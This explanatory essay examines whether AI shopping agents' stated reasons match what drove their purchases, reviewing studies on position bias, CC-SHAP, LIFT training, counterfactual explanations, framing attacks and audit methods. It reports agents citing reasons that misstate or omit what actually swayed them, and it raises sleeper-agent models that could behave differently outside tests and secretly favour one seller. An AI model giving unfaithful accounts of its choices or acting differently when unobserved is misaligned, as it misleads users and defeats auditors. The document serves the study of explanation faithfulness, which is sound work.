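The argument is stronger when the agent uses position only to break a tie. If two pairs are equally good and cost the same, taking the first is harmless, and most people wouldn't think to mention it. A complete answer would be "both were good, so I took the first", which would also be useful because the user would learn that the other pair would have done just as well.

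An explanation can also omit a cue by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) collected 128 explanations for each question and measured how often a faithful one appeared among the first few. With a hint that cited a professor's opinion, the rate for one small Gemma model reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations, while other models stayed below 50%. With two other kinds of hint, extra explanations made little difference. The paper concludes that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

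But a shopper reads only one explanation. If a model mentioned a cue in 13% of its explanations, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations mentioned it, but 87% of shoppers would read one that left it out. Finding a mention among many explanations shows that a model can report a cue, but not that it usually does.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a different possibility, that a model may not recognise the feature that biased it, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to mention it. An experimenter can check by asking the agent which listing came first. If it can't say, it probably couldn't have reported a position effect either. That may excuse the omission, but the user still doesn't learn what influenced the choice.

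Coders should therefore record whether the agent says position mattered, denies that it did, or doesn't mention it. An agent that doesn't mention position may just be keeping its answer short, but an experiment can show that a denial is false.

### Consistent answers or a view inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank object more fundamentally to the whole approach. They argue that a test that edits inputs and compares outputs measures whether a model is consistent with itself. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model might produce its choices and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. Those processes might not even share parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of these tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results varied widely from test to test.

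Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. In the headphones case, it would compare how much "4.6 stars" mattered for the purchase and for the words "higher rating". They estimate the contributions by hiding random combinations of words from the model, which also helps with redundant causes. In the example with the rating and the badge, averaging over such combinations would credit each with 35 points, compared with 4 points when only one is removed at a time. But they accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures consistency, and they regard a true measure of faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

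The best reply is that a shopper mostly needs to know what the agent will do, which is what Mayne, Kang and colleagues' prediction test measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes tests of such predictions with people and LLM judges. Karvonen and colleagues also treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour. On this view, an explanation that correctly predicts the agent's choices is useful whatever happened inside the model.

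Reading a model's internal activity doesn't yet seem to help with these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. They then let it use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions. When an edit did change behaviour, one tool's output explicitly linked the cause to its effect only 0.6% of the time.

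The objection still matters when an agent might behave differently outside the test. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models whose consistent answers hide deceptive inner workings. A shopping agent could explain itself accurately in a mock shop but favour one company's products on that company's real site without saying so. No number of edits in the mock shop would reveal this. Experimenters can reduce the risk by testing on copies of real pages, but they can't rule it out by watching behaviour alone.

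### When a match is only a lucky guess

The opposite error is to credit an agent for a reason it could have guessed. Almost anyone would name price and rating. An agent that always cites the rating will be right whenever the rating decided the purchase, but someone who always gave that answer without seeing the page would be right just as often. Such guesses could partly explain the overall agreement in ABxLab between what agents mention and what affects their choices.

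Mayne, Kang and colleagues took two precautions against this. They first measured how well an observer could predict a model's answer to a related question without an explanation, and counted only the improvement that the explanation brought:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the percentage by which an explanation reduces an observer's error rate. If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

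The researchers also replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations consistently helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger, so generic good sense can't account for all of the gain. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model that makes up a reason draws on the same preferences that shaped its answer, so its explanation might help observers more than another model's without identifying what decided that particular case.

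A shopping experiment can use the same control. Researchers give a second model the page and the purchase and have it infer the agent's reasons. Coders then compare both sets of reasons with the factors that measurably affected the choice. If the agent's stated reasons match those factors no better than the second model's inferences do, they are not evidence that the agent has access to what drove its choice.

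Pages with equal prices and ratings also help here, because the usual guess is wrong on them. An agent that can report what decided its choice should give a different explanation on these pages, while one that is guessing will probably still cite the rating.

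## What would make an agent's stated reasons more reliable?

Suppose an agent buys the $79 headphones because they are at the top of the page, but writes that it chose them for their higher rating. A developer could train the agent to admit that position mattered. Someone could instead remove the effect of position, so that the rating decides the purchase and the agent's explanation becomes true. This wouldn't make the agent better at explaining itself, but the agent would then be choosing for a reason it can properly cite.

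Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from outside shopping.

### Training answers to depend on the written reasoning

Plunkett and colleagues made models better at describing their preferences by training them on correct reports, but this requires knowing the correct reports in advance. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by training a model so that its answer depends on the reasoning it writes down.

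The model first answers a question in numbered steps. A program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a related subject, rewritten in the model's own style, and the model writes the rest of the reasoning again. The researchers then measure how much less likely the original answer has become:

score = ln P(original answer | original reasoning) − ln P(original answer | altered reasoning)

A score of 0 means the step made no difference, and a score of 3 means that altering it made the original answer about 20 times (e³) less likely.

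For training, the researchers keep altered examples that score between 0.5 and 8. Below 0.5, the model has typically ignored or corrected the inserted fact, and above 8, the text is typically incoherent. The model trains only on the text after the inserted fact, with more weight on higher-scoring examples. To protect accuracy, they also add the correct answer to the end of examples that score high enough.

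One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave four sensible reasoning steps and the right answer, but every step scored zero, which means the answer didn't depend on any of them. After training, it gave three steps that each scored about 3.

The table compares models trained with LIFT with the same models trained only to give correct answers. GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions.

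| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA score | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

The researchers report increases of up to 1,722% on StrategyQA, but those scores started close to zero. Even after training, altering a step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning made its original answer only about 1.8 times less likely. They also report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic fell 9 points, more than their error margins allow for. Without the added correct answers, Qwen3-8B's score on arithmetic rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

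This may not help much with listings, because LIFT makes the answer depend on the text but doesn't ensure that the text reflects what influenced the model on the page. If a badge determined what the agent noted down, as in the earlier example, LIFT wouldn't make the agent mention the badge. A version for shopping would have to edit the listings instead, and reward the agent for naming the attributes that changed its pick.

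LIFT also leaves out the examples in which a model notices a bad step and recovers. A shopping agent trained this way might become more likely to buy the wrong pair after misreading a rating. Its notes would be more useful to someone checking them before payment, but its mistakes would do more damage if nobody checked.

### Reasons that can be checked by making the edit

An agent could also say what would have changed its mind, for example "I would have chosen the $72 pair if its rating were higher." This is a counterfactual self-explanation, and an experimenter can check it by raising the rating and running the errand again.

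Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten open models ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited it as little as possible to change its own label, and then labelled the edited review. In the other task, it judged how two sentences were logically related. The researchers counted an edit as a faithful explanation if the label changed.

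Larger models succeeded much more often, with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in size, after controlling for the task, the model family and the prompt. The range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters covers about six doublings, or more than 70 points, so the trend can't continue far beyond the largest models tested. Larger models also concentrated their edits on the words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

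The researchers also asked the model to identify the main reasons for its label before editing the text. Its edits were then smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they changed the label less often. Someone reading the edits would have thought the explanations had improved. A developer who makes a shopping agent list its key reasons first could likewise get neater explanations that predict its choices less well.

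These tasks had only two labels, and success doesn't show that a model identified what determined its original answer. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" throughout a review would change most models' labels, whatever they had based their original labels on. In the headphones example, the condition "if its rating were higher" is similarly easy to satisfy unless the agent gives a number.

Including a number in a stated reason lets us check it against the weights that Allouah and colleagues estimated. In the earlier example, the $79 pair is on top and has the "Overall Pick" tag and 4.6 stars, while the $72 pair has 4.4. By those estimates, GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to buy either pair if the $72 pair had about 4.8 stars. So the agent would usually be right if it said "I would have chosen the $72 pair if it had 4.9 stars," but usually wrong if it said 4.7, because at that rating it would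 still buy the $79 pair about 70% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash would switch to the $72 pair because of its rating only if that rating were almost 5 stars, the maximum, but it would usually switch if only the tag moved. An explanation that cited only a higher rating would leave out the change more likely to alter the choice. So it is worth asking an agent for the smallest change that would have altered its pick.

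### Cleaning the text

Agents often rely on product-comparison articles, whose writers know how to influence readers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, ICML 2026) presents FramingBench, which measures how 19 techniques from advertising and communication research affect seven models' product rankings. The techniques change how an article presents the products but not their specifications. They changed every model's rankings, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, and one technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

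Standard defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages were largely ineffective, presumably because a flattering comparison contains no malicious instruction to detect. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* instead proposes cleaning the documents before the model ranks the products and having users state their criteria. The abstract describes both as more effective but gives no figures.

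*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect of cleaner text on a different kind of choice, between software tools whose providers write their own descriptions. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people. One tool could send to only 3 recipients but was described with praise such as "world-class", and the other could send to 500. Wang described each tool either in a paragraph or in separate fields, including one for the limit. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose a capable tool across four tasks with numeric limits.

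| Format | Without praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields | 88% | 75% |

Using fields and removing the praise raised the share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. The fields made little difference when there was no praise, so they helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, a slightly larger model, the fields had no effect by themselves, but removing the praise raised the share by 13 percentage points.

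The cleaner format also made order matter less. On these tasks, listing a tool second instead of first changed nano's choices by 71 points in the original format and by 20 points in the cleaner one, which used fields and no praise. But warning the agents that some tools came from commercial partners affected only one of five models in an earlier experiment, and telling agents to ignore position did little in ACES.

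Wang calls the main results provisional because independent raters had not yet checked the praise for hidden factual claims. Wang also chose some of the comparisons, including the one in the table, after seeing the data. But *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) had a similar result on another subject. It examined how models' recommendations change when the same probability describes a possible gain instead of a possible loss. Putting the probabilities into one standard form reduced these changes to 6.7% of matched comparisons.

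Someone has to decide what counts as clutter on a shopping site. Removing "world-class" from a description loses nothing, but removing "cannot be returned" could cost the user money, and a best-seller badge is somewhere in between. So whoever chooses what to remove makes part of the decision that the user left open. Someone also has to check that the fields are true, which Wang didn't test.

Criteria stated by the user avoid the first problem because the user decides what matters. As we saw earlier, they can drastically change what the agent chooses, but they also give it a reason to repeat in its explanation. They therefore improve the basis of the choice more clearly than they improve the explanation.

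### Shuffling the listings

Even after the text is cleaned, the listings still appear in some order, which can affect the agent's choice. Wadi and Ma found that more reasoning can reduce this effect. Shuffling the listings deals with it more directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple rule for models that judge which of two answers is better. The model compares the answers in both orders, and its verdict is accepted if it stays the same and recorded as a tie if it changes.

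In the headphones example, the ACES estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the $79 pair 96% of the time when it is on top and 66% of the time when the positions are swapped. If it made the choice once in each order, it would pick the $79 pair both times in about 63% of cases and the $72 pair both times in about 1%. In the remaining 35% or so, it would pick a different pair each time, and could tell the user that the two were too close to choose between. That would be more useful than a confident remark about the rating.

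Rerunning the errand without shuffling the listings is a much weaker check, because an agent that always takes the top listing will look perfectly consistent until that listing moves. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested models that pick whichever option they give the highest probability. On repeated questions, the Jev models lost about 9% of their initially correct answers when the options stayed in the same order, and about 27% when the order changed. Even when all eight answers in the original order agreed, they were right only 54% to 55% of the time.

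Longer lists need more runs. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested three small open models on ranking 25 films or books, with the list presented in 20 different orders. The next table shows the film results for one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B. I converted the paper's measure of agreement into the chance that the model ranked a pair of films the same way when given two differently ordered lists.

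| Method | Runs per ranking | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 82% |
| Combine three shuffled rankings | 3 | 87% |
| Take the top film, shuffle the rest, and repeat | 25 | 91% |

A fourth method tried to correct for the model's average bias toward some positions. It evened out how often each position led to a high rank, but the model then ranked pairs the same way only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Individual choices were least stable under this method, yet an auditor who checked only whether each position ranked high equally often would have approved it.

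*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a more efficient way to use the runs. A model scores each option separately, so order can't affect the scores, and then compares the best candidates in rotated orders. Separate scoring alone was right on 63.3% of the paper's test questions, and adding the rotated comparison raised this to 69.0%. Comparing the best candidates in only one order did almost as well, at 68.3%, but 15.8% of the choices changed when the order did. With the method, an agent that does computer tasks by clicking completed 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21, which is a small gain, and it still failed most of them.

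If a page has eight listings, the agent has to choose eight times instead of once, with the whole page rotated each time so that every listing takes every position once. It only has to browse the shop once, because it can save the listings and repeat the comparison. The extra work is probably acceptable when buying a washing machine but not when buying toothpaste.

Shuffling the listings can't reveal the influence of something that moves with a listing, such as a tag. By the ACES estimates, Gemini 2.5 Flash would buy the $79 pair in both orders about 88% of the time, largely because of its "Overall Pick" tag. If the agent said it chose the pair for its rating, its choice would usually stay the same after the shuffle, but its explanation would still omit the most important influence.

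If an agent combines several runs and buys whichever pair won most often, a reason from one run describes only that run. The agent should also report the vote, for example "this pair won in seven of eight orders", because the vote determined the final choice.

### Asking one question before buying

A user who asks for good headphones may not know which trade-off the agent will face until the agent has found the options. The agent could then ask, "The better-rated pair costs $7 more for an extra 0.2 stars. Is that worth it to you?" If the user says yes, the agent should buy the $79 pair; otherwise it should buy the $72 pair. The user can check the purchase against their answer, regardless of where the listings appear on the page.

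A useful question has to be about a difference between the leading options, and each answer has to determine which one to buy. "Do you care about quality or price?" would be less useful, because neither answer settles the trade-off between those options.

Researchers have started to build tests for agents that ask questions. *EComAgentBench* contains 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products and reviews, in which the agent learns some of the shopper's requirements only by asking the right question. It tests whether the agent finds out what the shopper wants, but doesn't test whether the agent then explains its choice accurately.

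Such tests are cheap to run with simulated shoppers. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), GPT-4o played shoppers with fixed personalities and answered each of 109 questions ten times. Another model rated 94.4% of the answers as agreeing with the majority answer to the same question, and most of the others differed only in wording, such as "under $50" and "$30 to $50". Real people may well be less consistent, particularly about a trade-off they have never considered.

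So the argument for asking a question comes mainly from reasoning through the example. Asking also has a risk that LIFT and shuffling don't, because the agent chooses what to ask. If it has already settled on the $79 pair because of the badge, it might ask whether the user wants "a trusted, popular model" and then cite the answer as its reason. The user should see the actual options and prices with the question.

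### Checks that need only inputs and outputs

A user can start by checking the facts in an agent's stated reason. If the agent says it chose a listing for its higher rating, the user can open the other listing and compare. This catches only reasons that misdescribe the page, but it takes a minute and doesn't require rerunning the agent.

For a larger purchase, the user can copy the two or three best listings into a new conversation and ask the same question, then repeat this in another new conversation with the order reversed and the badges deleted. The conversations have to be new because a model that can see its earlier pick tends to stick to it. If the pick changes, the original reason was at least incomplete or the choice was close. If the pick stays the same, that is only weak evidence that order and badges didn't matter, because each version was run only once. Copied text may also affect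 the agent differently from the original page.

An auditor can test more systematically without seeing inside the model. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* gives sellers a version of the edit-and-rerun test that works equally well for auditors if they also record the stated reasons. An auditor who can't edit a live shop can use a mock one like ACES. The auditor could also ask the agent for the smallest change that would have altered its pick, then make that change and run the agent on the page many times to see whether the pick changes.

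The auditor also has to know how much the answers vary when nothing changes. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) repeated the same product queries and measured what share of the products named in either of two answers appeared in both. That share averaged 0.421 for Google's AI Overview, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. If each answer named five products, two AI Overview answers would have about three in common, and two ChatGPT answers would have one or two. ChatGPT's answers overlapped with each other about as much as they did with AI Overview's.

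Conversations vary even more. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), a simulated buyer repeated a shopping conversation 15 times for each of ten prompts. As the conversations diverged, the overlap across runs in the websites the model retrieved fell from 0.387 in the first turn to 0.084 in the third. If an agent asks questions, an auditor should therefore script the shopper's answers and compare edited pages with unedited ones at the same point in the conversation.
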